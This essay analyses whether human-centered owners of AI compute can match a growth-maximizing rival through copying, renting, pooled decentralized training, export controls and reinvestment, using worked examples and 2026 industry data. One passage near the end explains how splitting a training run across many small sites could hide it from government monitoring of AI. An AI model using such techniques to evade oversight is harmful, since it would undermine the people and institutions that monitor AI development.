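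Money also creates a feedback loop, which copying affects less directly. A company with better AI earns more or attracts more investment, and can then buy more compute to train still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop already evident in individual companies. A rival that copies the company's algorithms may take some of its customers. But if better models raise the company's revenue fast enough, its compute can grow in a self-reinforcing way, as in the p = 2 example, even though everyone has the same algorithms. The assumption that twice the resources add twice as much would then be false. A copier could prevent this only if it also had the trained models, or if competition reduced what the leader earned from them.

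In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists behind the paper wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Present data therefore give little support for treating enormous gaps as inevitable, but they don't exclude the fast growth that would make a six-month delay damaging.

### When sharing is what drives the acceleration

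A leader that cuts off its rivals might also slow itself down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that learn from one another. For each laboratory, it compares the extra progress an improvement makes possible with the increasing difficulty of research. Improvements amplify one another if the resulting value is above 1, and their effect dies away if it is below 1.

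Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and, through copying, 0.6 at the other. The total is 1.2, which is more than the original improvement, so progress accelerates. If the laboratories stop copying each other, an improvement leads to only 0.6 of another at the same laboratory, then 0.36 in the next round and 0.22 in the one after, so neither could sustain the acceleration alone.

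Burtsev simulates this with three laboratories, whose capabilities gradually diverge when they share little. The first laboratory to reach his illustrative threshold for superintelligence takes 16.5 years when they share little and 12.6 years when they share a lot, even though he assumes 20 percent less research effort in the second case. He chose the values to illustrate how the mechanisms differ, so the years are not forecasts. A laboratory far enough ahead to exceed 1 by itself would lose less from secrecy.

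Even if everyone shares the same software, they still have to wait for enough compute to run it. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the world has twice the compute that AGI requires when AGI arrives, superintelligence requires 100 times as much as AGI, and compute grows by about 25 percent a year. Compute would then need to grow another 50-fold, which would take more than 15 years however good the shared algorithms were. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is currently growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years.

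## Whether the compute can be bought or rented

A chip can serve only one user at a time, but its owner can sell it or rent it out. An imitator with too few chips may be able to rent more at the price its rival pays. In that case it needs money, and premise (4), that a poorer owner cannot readily make up the difference in compute, holds only if the imitator can't raise the money or can't find anyone to sell or rent it chips.

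By March 2026, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026). In the software-repair example, the owner with 1,000 chips would have to pay about $2 billion a year at that price to rent another 99,000 and match the larger owner's 100,000. Investors might provide the money if they expected the chips to earn more than the rent. Those earnings depend partly on the method the owner runs on the chips.

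### Bidding for the same chips

Suppose companies A and B both want to rent chips from a cloud provider that has 14,000. Each company serves its best-paying customers first, so each additional chip earns less than the one before. With the usual method, a company's first chip earns $4 an hour, and the amount an additional chip earns falls by 25 cents an hour for every thousand chips the company rents. A has a secret method that doubles what each of its chips earns. Both companies keep renting until one more chip would cost more than it earns, and the provider charges the highest price at which it can rent out every chip.

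| | A's chips | B's chips | Rent per chip-hour | A's hourly profit | B's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the method | 10,000 | 4,000 | $3.00 | $25,000 | $2,000 |
| B has copied it | 7,000 | 7,000 | $4.50 | $12,250 | $12,250 |

As premise (3) implies, getting the method doesn't immediately give B more chips. But it doubles what each chip is worth to B, so B can pay for 3,000 chips that A would otherwise have rented. Copying therefore helps an imitator get more compute as well as make better use of what it has.

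However, much of the benefit goes to the cloud provider. Its income rises from $42,000 to $63,000 an hour, while the two companies' combined profit falls from $27,000 to $24,500. Once both companies have the method, they compete for the chips to run it on and drive up the rent. If A owned the 14,000 chips, B could still rent half of them and do as much work as A, but A would collect $31,500 an hour in rent from B. Renting can therefore let an imitator do as much work as its rival without earning as much, and it needs that income to gain influence.

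The example also shows how scruples might reduce a company's share of the chips. A human-centered owner can give away its profits and still afford to bid as much for a chip today, but refusing profitable work lowers what it can bid. If B has copied the method but turns down enough work to earn 10 percent less from each chip, it ends up with about 6,500 chips to A's 7,500. The loss is small because A's earnings per chip fall as it expands. If neither company's earnings per chip fell with size, A would outbid B for every chip.

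Something like this bidding took place in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data center, Colossus 1, and part of a second. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, presumably because it expected to earn more from the chips than xAI could.

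### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of this compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

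The leading AI developers are not always large owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
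| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI probably used more than any other developer while owning very little, and its compute grew about 17-fold in two years. This is good evidence that an AI's owner can overcome a shortage of machines if investors and customers provide enough money. Companies will also rent chips to a competitor. Google, for example, is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Google's own models for business customers.

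The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving more than half to others. Much of the world's AI compute is also outside the largest data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026. Together they amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the compute then deployed.

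A small imitator has many possible suppliers. More than 300 new providers began renting out H100s in 2025, according to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. An imitator that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has far fewer, and some of those suppliers develop competing models.

### Prices, contracts and waiting times

The new providers helped bring down the price of renting an H100, which by Introl's account fell 64 percent as supply caught up with demand. Demand then rose again, and the price on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, wider use of open-weight models and new investment in AI companies. The price of renting the newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to a price index that the investor Tunguz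 (2026) cites.

By November, renting an H100 without a long contract cost $2 to $12 an hour, with a median of about $3.39, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article published by a company that rents out chips. Customers usually pay more to avoid a long contract, so the median does not show how much one-year prices had risen since March.

During the spring shortage, some buyers could not get chips even at the higher price. The Technology Express reports that providers had sold out of every type of chip available without a long contract, and that existing customers were holding on to theirs. A customer who had signed for a year in October was paying 28 percent less in March than a new customer. An imitator with a better method couldn't outbid that customer for the chips until the contract ended, unless the customer agreed to sublet them. Long contracts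 therefore delay the transfer of chips in the two-company example, but don't prevent it.

Borrowing costs can put a small owner at a more lasting disadvantage. Suppose a buyer borrows $30,000 for a chip that lasts four years and repays the loan in equal yearly installments over that time. The chip costs about $8,460 a year at 5 percent interest and about $10,510 a year at 15 percent, or 24 percent more. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, technology companies sometimes use their data centers as collateral for loans or share ownership with outside investors. An owner with few machines and no steady income has less to offer a lender.

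The largest buyers also have enormous budgets. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers have accounted for about half of its data-center revenue since 2024. A manufacturer that can't fill every order has good reason to serve such customers first.

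New supply takes weeks to years to arrive. In the shortage of early 2026, buyers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, faced waits into the middle of the year, according to *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*. Surging demand also raised the price of memory, which every AI server needs. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install delivered machines in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Large new data centers take longer because they need buildings and power. In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity that will come into service over a number of years, although Amazon aimed to provide one gigawatt before the end of 2026.

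A company with enough money can still increase its compute very fast. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months since 2024.

Slow supply mainly delays an imitator, and a constant delay does not reduce its share unless growth accelerates. An imitator that nobody will sell to does much worse. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, an imitator that had 5 percent of today's compute and could not add more would have 1.7 percent of the total after one year and 0.6 percent after two.

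### Buying chips to keep them from rivals

In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson describes how a single company might turn a temporary lead in AI into a monopoly. The first company to automate AI research might improve its algorithms very quickly, then buy up the vast majority of AI compute before its rivals caught up. He suggests it could pay for the compute by raising more money from investors, if its demonstrations were much better than anyone else's, or by using each chip much more productively, thanks to its better algorithms.

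The second argument is about bidding, and a rival can remove the company's bidding advantage by copying its algorithms. Investors might also offer less money once several companies could give the same demonstration. But the company would still own the chips it had already bought, and rivals couldn't rent them without its consent.

A company might also pay for chips it hardly needs in order to keep them from a rival. In the two-company example, A can rent all 14,000 only if it pays more than B's first chip would earn:

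| | Price A must pay | A's hourly profit if it shares the chips | A's hourly profit if it takes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the method | $4 | $25,000 | $7,000 |
| B has copied it | $8 | $12,250 | −$49,000 |

Shutting B out costs A $18,000 an hour in lost profit while the method is secret, and about $61,000 an hour once B has copied it. Copying therefore gives the imitator some protection, because excluding it becomes more expensive. B is most at risk of being shut out before the method spreads, when A can buy chips or sign long contracts and B still can't afford to bid much.

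A hoard of chips also loses its value unless the buyer keeps adding to it. A company that had bought every AI chip in the world at the start of 2025, and none afterward, would have had only about a third of the total by the end of the year. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so buying most of the new supply would cost over $500 billion a year. That is more than 12 times Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

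But ownership could become much more concentrated even if nobody tries to hoard compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the total. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if their combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. At that point they could grow no faster than chip production, and other buyers would have to outbid one of them for almost any large quantity of chips.

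### American limits on chips for China

A government can block a purchase of compute without outbidding the buyer. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, so even a rich company may be unable to buy them legally. US officials changed the limits several times in 2025 and 2026. They tightened controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200.

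By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to congressional documents described in Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures* (2026). If each chip was about as fast as an H100, as the H200 is by peak speed, together they would provide nearly as much compute as Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The approved chips were not necessarily delivered, however. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

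Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that US licensing rules applied to shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The rules did not apply to a foreign data center that kept the chips and sold access to them over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license when a supplier knows that a data center will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

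The rule counts the chips in linked data centers together. It can also apply to chips installed years ago if a data center's operator starts using them for such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut them off. The Commerce Department will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Because officials think buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are especially likely to pass chips on, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

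Under a limit of 750 chips, a Chinese company that has a model's weights can still do useful work on chips it rents abroad without a license, but one that has copied only a method for training the largest models would need far more than 750. Eight H100s are enough to run the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 of them could repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5 in about seven months, but would need seven years to repeat GPT-5's.

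AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis's research, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), reports that $12.58 billion of cloud companies' business had been delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and continue to run models overseas.

Some chips reach China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Trade records are consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Smuggling on this scale suggests that many Chinese buyers could afford the chips and lacked only a legal seller.

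The national totals are harder to interpret. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Over the whole period, China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the compute, because its chips were slower on average. By these figures, the United States received more than seven times as much compute as China. But Goldman Sachs, cited by Heffernan, projects that the big American companies will also spend about seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2026, $764 billion to $102 billion. Unequal budgets alone could therefore explain much of the gap. The controls probably also reduce Chinese spending, since companies have less reason to budget for chips they can't buy, so the totals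 don't show how much of the gap the controls caused.

Heffernan also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months in model quality without distillation. Distillation would cut that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. If the estimate is right, copying makes up for a good part of the missing compute, at least in how capable each model is.

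Refusing to sell chips costs the United States less during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell them to someone else. The Institute for Progress notes that H200s and Nvidia's newest chips use the same manufacturing capacity, and calculates that under current conditions the United States loses more computing power from each H200 sold to China than China gains. Nvidia has reportedly moved some of that capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand. A company that hoards chips has to pay for all of them, but when a government bans a sale, its own companies may buy the chips instead.

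Refusing to sell chips can also end up only delaying a buyer who finds another source. While official Nvidia exports were paused, Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the rated speed of its chips, which may overstate their practical performance. Chinese laboratories still complain of shortages, but Z.ai already runs its models on Chinese chips. Few other countries could replace Nvidia in this way. By refusing to license chip purchases, the United States could therefore stop a human-centered company in most other countries much more easily than a growth maximizer in China.

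## One large owner against many small ones

An owner that can't buy or rent enough compute might pool its compute with other owners. The 99 groups in the earlier argument were parts of a majority, each as large as the majority's rival. If a majority instead consists of many separate owners, each much smaller than the rival, none of them can do alone what the rival does.

### A training run too large for one small owner

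Suppose a growth maximizer has 30 units of compute and seventy human-centered owners have one unit each, where a unit is a fixed amount of chip time per year. Training a competitive model takes 10 units and has to be repeated every year. All seventy owners know the method, but any one of them would need ten years to train the model, and it would be long out of date by then. The strong version of the argument therefore holds for each of them, because the copied method is worthless to each owner alone, even though together they own 70 percent of the compute.

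The problem is that the training run is *indivisible*, meaning that an owner who can pay for a tenth of it gets nothing competitive in return. If the owners pool their compute, they can pay for a whole run. And because weights are non-rival, one run is enough for all of them. Each member can copy the finished model and run it on the compute it has left. The result depends on how many separate groups they form:

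| How the seventy organize | Compute spent on training | Compute left to run copies | Compared with the maximizer's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven groups of 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Five groups of 14 | 50 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| Two groups of 35 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 to 1 |
| One group of 70 | 10 | 60 | 3 to 1 |

The seventy started with 2.3 times as much compute as the maximizer. In a single group, they can run 3 times as many copies. Pooling therefore does more than make up for their small size. If H is the small owners' total, M the maximizer's compute and T the cost of training, then

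(H − T) / (M − T) > H / M whenever H > M and M > T.

Training uses the same fixed amount of compute on both sides, which is a larger fraction of the smaller total. If it used 25 units, the seventy would have 45 left and the maximizer 5, an advantage of 9 to 1. But small owners would lose ground if they held less compute than the maximizer. If they had 30 units between them, the maximizer had 70, and training used 10 on each side, pooling would leave them with 20 against 60, a worse ratio than they started with.

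Taylor's theorem about coalitions also applies here, but only if the seventy act together. With 70 percent of the compute, they could form two groups of 30 that each do what the maximizer does, which would give the coalition at least two-thirds of the total. A single group does better because it needs only one training run.

The example assumes that the owners trust one another enough to set up a joint venture, that they all get the finished weights, and that chips in seventy places can work on one training run.

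### Training one model in many places

In ordinary training, each chip works out corrections to the weights from its own portion of the text, and the chips exchange these corrections after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

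Engineers get around this by communicating less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites can also compress the changes, for instance by sending only the largest ones. Both shortcuts make training somewhat less effective.

The largest model trained this way, as far as its developers knew in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI and researchers from the Canadian institute Mila trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, usually with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each round had 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of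 the time.

The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and a thousandth of the one for Grok 4. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data and methods differed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of spreading out the training.

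The company Pluralis Research used less powerful machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional cluster of H100s would have.

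Adding sites also reduces how much the model learns from the same computation. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site, and 70 sites would need 2.3 times as much. In the example, such losses would have these effects:

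| Compute the seventy need, compared with training in one place | Cost of training | Left to run copies | Advantage over the maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 60 | 3 to 1 |
| 1.6 times (the efficiency of the Pluralis run) | 15.9 | 54.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2.3 times (the trend for 70 sites) | 22.9 | 47.1 | 2.4 to 1 |

In the last row, the losses cancel nearly all of what the seventy gained by training only once, which returns them to about the 2.3 to 1 they started with. This is still far better than having no competitive model. They could avoid the losses by renting out their own chips and using the income to rent one large data center together.

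There is more doubt about whether small owners could assemble enough compute for the largest models than about whether the method works. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network of this kind, which Covenant AI was using, was about 300 times slower than a leading data center. Enough chips do exist, since the largest data centers held less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute. Volunteers have also lent computers on a large scale before. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

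The compute used for internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used for the largest training runs overall has recently grown 5-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but thinks this is unlikely because the networks would struggle to attract enough machines.

Public institutions have begun to try the method too. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run that linked the supercomputers Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands for about a day. The model had 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant AI's.

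Large owners can use these techniques too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, proposes dividing a training run into groups of chips that don't wait for one another, so that one failure doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a run divided into 16 groups spent 86 percent of the time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a conventional run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. In tests on roughly a thousand real chips, the method produced models of similar quality to those from ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single run across a dozen sites sharing 10 gigawatts of power, though Epoch expects developers to build larger individual data centers first. A maximizer with many data centers could therefore combine them more easily than seventy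 strangers could combine theirs, because it already owns the connections and doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

### Who does the work and who gets the weights

A participant in a joint training run might send in useless work and still collect a share of the benefits. Covenant AI paid contributors and, instead of trusting them, automatically measured how much each contribution improved the model on small samples of text. A participant lost points if its contribution helped more with random text than with the text it was assigned, because it had probably copied someone else's work. The system also limited how much any single contribution could change the model. These measures make it possible to train with strangers, but they don't control what the strangers do with the model afterward.

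Covenant AI put its weights online. Doing the same in the example would give all seventy equal access, but the maximizer could also download the model and avoid using 10 units for its own training. It would then have 30 units for running copies against the others' 60, and their advantage would fall to 2 to 1, below the original 2.3 to 1. If the seventy instead obtained the maximizer's weights and trained nothing, their advantage would be 3.5 to 1. A small owner who only wants a useful model loses nothing by publishing it, but a coalition trying to preserve its share of influence has a reason to keep the weights among its members.

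Among seventy members, somebody is likely to leak them. Pluralis deals with this by never giving any participant the whole model. Each machine holds only one of seven stages, and Avraham and colleagues hope this will keep the model's value within the network of people who trained it. A dissatisfied member can't sell the model to the maximizer, but it also can't run the model on its own chips the way members do in the pooling example. It depends on the others to keep the network going and give it fair access. Pluralis still ran the service that admitted machines to the training run.

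### Europe's shared data centers

The European Union is trying to pool money and chips on a much larger scale. It plans to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers where companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run models. In July, EuroHPC JU, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, invited bids in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It would buy computing time from the new centers together with member states, and hopes this guaranteed income will attract over €20 billion in private investment.

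EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and is overseeing 19 smaller "AI factories", so European governments can share machines. The gigafactories have gone more slowly. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, and at one point the Commission expected to choose the sites by the end of that year. According to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), the Commission had expected four or five interested groups and heard from 77.

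Interest was slow to turn into bids. In October 2026, after receiving no offers, the Commission moved the original deadline from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for the medium-sized centers until February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. Bidders for the largest centers later got until December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Spain's bid alone involves the national government, the government of Catalonia, a bank, a construction company, a telephone company and an AI company.

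By late November, construction had not begun. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by another news site, gives several reasons. Only €1 billion of the promised €5 billion in EU money was available, and the rest depended on a budget that politicians had not yet agreed on. Industry experts also doubted that many European companies wanted to rent chips to train their own models. Under the tender, compute would be split equally between training and running models, but the experts put demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running.

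The plans are also small compared with what the leading developers have. IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs* reports that each center should have well over 100,000 advanced chips and the Commission wants the first ones running by mid-2028. Seven centers with 100,000 chips each, all twice as fast as an H100, would provide 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than the estimate for OpenAI alone in December 2025. Public funding for the whole program would be up to €10 billion over several years, not much more than Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

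Building all seven wouldn't by itself give Europe the benefit in the pooling example. The seventy owners gained because they trained one model and shared it. The gigafactories would rent time to many customers, and each customer that trains a separate model pays the fixed cost again. A company that can't afford to train a competitive model today might not be able to afford it in a gigafactory either, unless it split the cost with other customers. It could also use another customer's model if that customer published the weights.

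### Agreement among owners with different aims

Christiano worried that groups with simple shared goals might find it easier to coordinate. The maximizer in the example is a single owner, so it needs nobody's agreement. The seventy might all care about human welfare and still disagree about whether to spend the proceeds on hospitals, schools or lower prices. A group of maximizers wouldn't necessarily find it easier to coordinate, because each wants to increase its own resources and not the others'.

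Christiano replied that people with different goals can still act together and settle their differences by dividing the proceeds, holding a lottery or voting. Suppose the joint venture has 70 equal owners and earns $70 million. Dividing the money gives each owner $1 million to use as it likes. If several would each rather build a hospital that costs the full amount, a lottery gives each a one-in-seventy chance of doing so. Voting works better for decisions that affect everyone, such as which requests the shared model should refuse.

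Each method has drawbacks. An owner who fears what the others would do with $70 million might refuse a lottery even though its expected payment is the same, and a majority can vote to ignore everyone else. Dividing the money works in the most cases, because the seventy can cooperate on training and running the model even if they disagree about almost everything else.

Even with a fair way to divide the proceeds, the venture has to attract its first members. If all seventy owners take part, each gives up a seventh of its compute for training, but if only twenty do, each gives up half. Each new member therefore reduces the share the others give up, and nobody wants to be among the first few. The owners could solve this with a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. European governments are trying something similar by promising to buy computing time before the data centers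 exist, but investors have less reason to rely on that promise while most of the money is missing.

Delay can do as much harm as inefficient training. The world's AI compute is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a planned data center of fixed computing power loses about a quarter of its future share of the world total for every twelve weeks it is late. Buying newer chips would make up for part of this loss. EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium-sized centers by twelve weeks, during which the maximizer can install more machines.

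### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano also points out that a majority can stop a minority instead of imitating it. If the maximizer is growing by means that the seventy refuse to use, such as selling addictive products, they could try to ban those means. If they succeeded, they would not need to match its profits.

Owning 70 units of compute doesn't by itself let the owner shut down anyone else's 30. Within its borders, a government can pass laws, cut off electricity, block chip sales or send inspectors into data centers, even if it owns no AI chips. US export controls, for instance, don't depend on the government owning any chips. A majority of compute owners without such authority would have to bargain with whoever had it, and the maximizer could bargain with them too.

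Compute is useful for stopping a rival because it is hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centers are an attractive point of control for governments because they are easy to detect and only a few companies own them. A ban on a training method would be much harder to enforce if the method ran on any laptop.

The technology that lets small owners pool their compute could weaken this control. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the largest training runs. For now, hiding a run this way takes a lot of extra compute. If the maximizer split its 10-unit training run among eight sites, it would need 15 units, which it has. If it used 10,000 small sites, it would need about 60, twice what it has. Better methods would reduce the extra compute needed by both the maximizer and the seventy. Once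 the maximizer had a model, it could spread out the running copies more easily than the training, because the copies don't need to exchange corrections after every step.

Having more compute does make it less painful to stop a rival that people depend on. If the maximizer's copies do a third as much work as the seventy's and a government shuts them down, the seventy can replace that work by diverting a third of their own capacity. If the maximizer had 70 units of compute and the others had 30, the others would have too few machines to replace its work, and voters might not accept the loss. The shutdown would also have to happen before the maximizer could carry out any threat to damage the others' machines.

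Stopping a rival takes coordination too. If the seventy agree not to rent chips to the maximizer, any one of them can profit by breaking the agreement, and the maximizer will pay more as other suppliers refuse. Even a ban by a single powerful government hasn't stopped smugglers from bringing large numbers of chips into China.

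## How much of its compute each owner puts back into growth

Human-centered owners could fall behind a growth maximizer even if they had overcome every problem that a shortage of compute causes. Suppose they own most of the world's chips, share one model, and copy each new method on the day a rival invents it. They still spend part of what their chips produce on people, while the maximizer spends everything on more chips. This disadvantage comes from their aims, so more compute wouldn't remove it. They would spend part of the extra output on people too.

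### A majority that reinvests less

An owner's *reinvestment rate* is the fraction of its output that it uses to acquire more productive resources. Suppose the human-centered owners start with 70 percent of all compute and reinvest 70 percent of their output, with the rest going to services such as hospitals and schools. A single maximizer has the other 30 percent of the compute and reinvests all its output. An owner of any size that reinvests everything grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.7 a year, which roughly doubles its compute every year.

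The human-centered owners grow at 70 percent of that rate, or 0.49 a year. If H is their compute and M the maximizer's, then after t years

H/M = (70/30) × e^(−0.21t).

The two sides are level when t = ln(70/30)/0.21, which is about four years. If the world starts with 100 units of compute, the figures are:

| Years | Human-centered owners' compute | Maximizer's compute | Human-centered share |
|---|---|---|---|
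| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 187 | 122 | 61% |
| 4 | 497 | 493 | 50% |
| 10 | 9,400 | 32,900 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 36 million | 3% |

So the share claim, that imitators keep the share they started with, fails here even though copying is free, instant and complete.

Starting with more compute delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The maximizer would catch up with human-centered owners who started with 90 percent after ten and a half years, and with those who started with 99 percent after 22 years. Spending less of their output on people can help more. If the owners who started with 70 percent reinvested 95 percent of their output, they would stay ahead for 24 years.

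Refusing profitable work has the same effect on growth as spending the income it would have brought in. An owner who turns down 30 percent of its possible income and reinvests the rest also grows at 0.49 a year.

Even the human-centered owners have 134 times as many chips after ten years as at the start, and can spend 134 times as much on people. But a maximizer with more than three times their compute could outbid them for land and electricity, or overpower them.

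### A one-time loss or a compounding one

Christiano lists people's preferences for things other than long-run influence as one way imitation could fail, but he does not expect them to cause a continuing decline. In his example, an unaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and spends all of them on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI might then end up with about 10 percent of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and suggests that a majority might be able to reverse even that, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai thought a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

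In the model above, the loss recurs every year. Christiano's view and the model can both be right, because there are two ways to pay for human welfare. The human-centered owners could permanently set aside 21 of their 70 units of compute, spend everything those produce on people, and reinvest everything the other 49 produce. At the start, this provides exactly as much for people as spending 30 percent of all output does, namely 14.7 units a year. The results then diverge:

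| How they pay for welfare | Yearly spending on people at the start | Yearly spending after ten years | Share of compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of all output | 14.7 | 1,970 | 22% |
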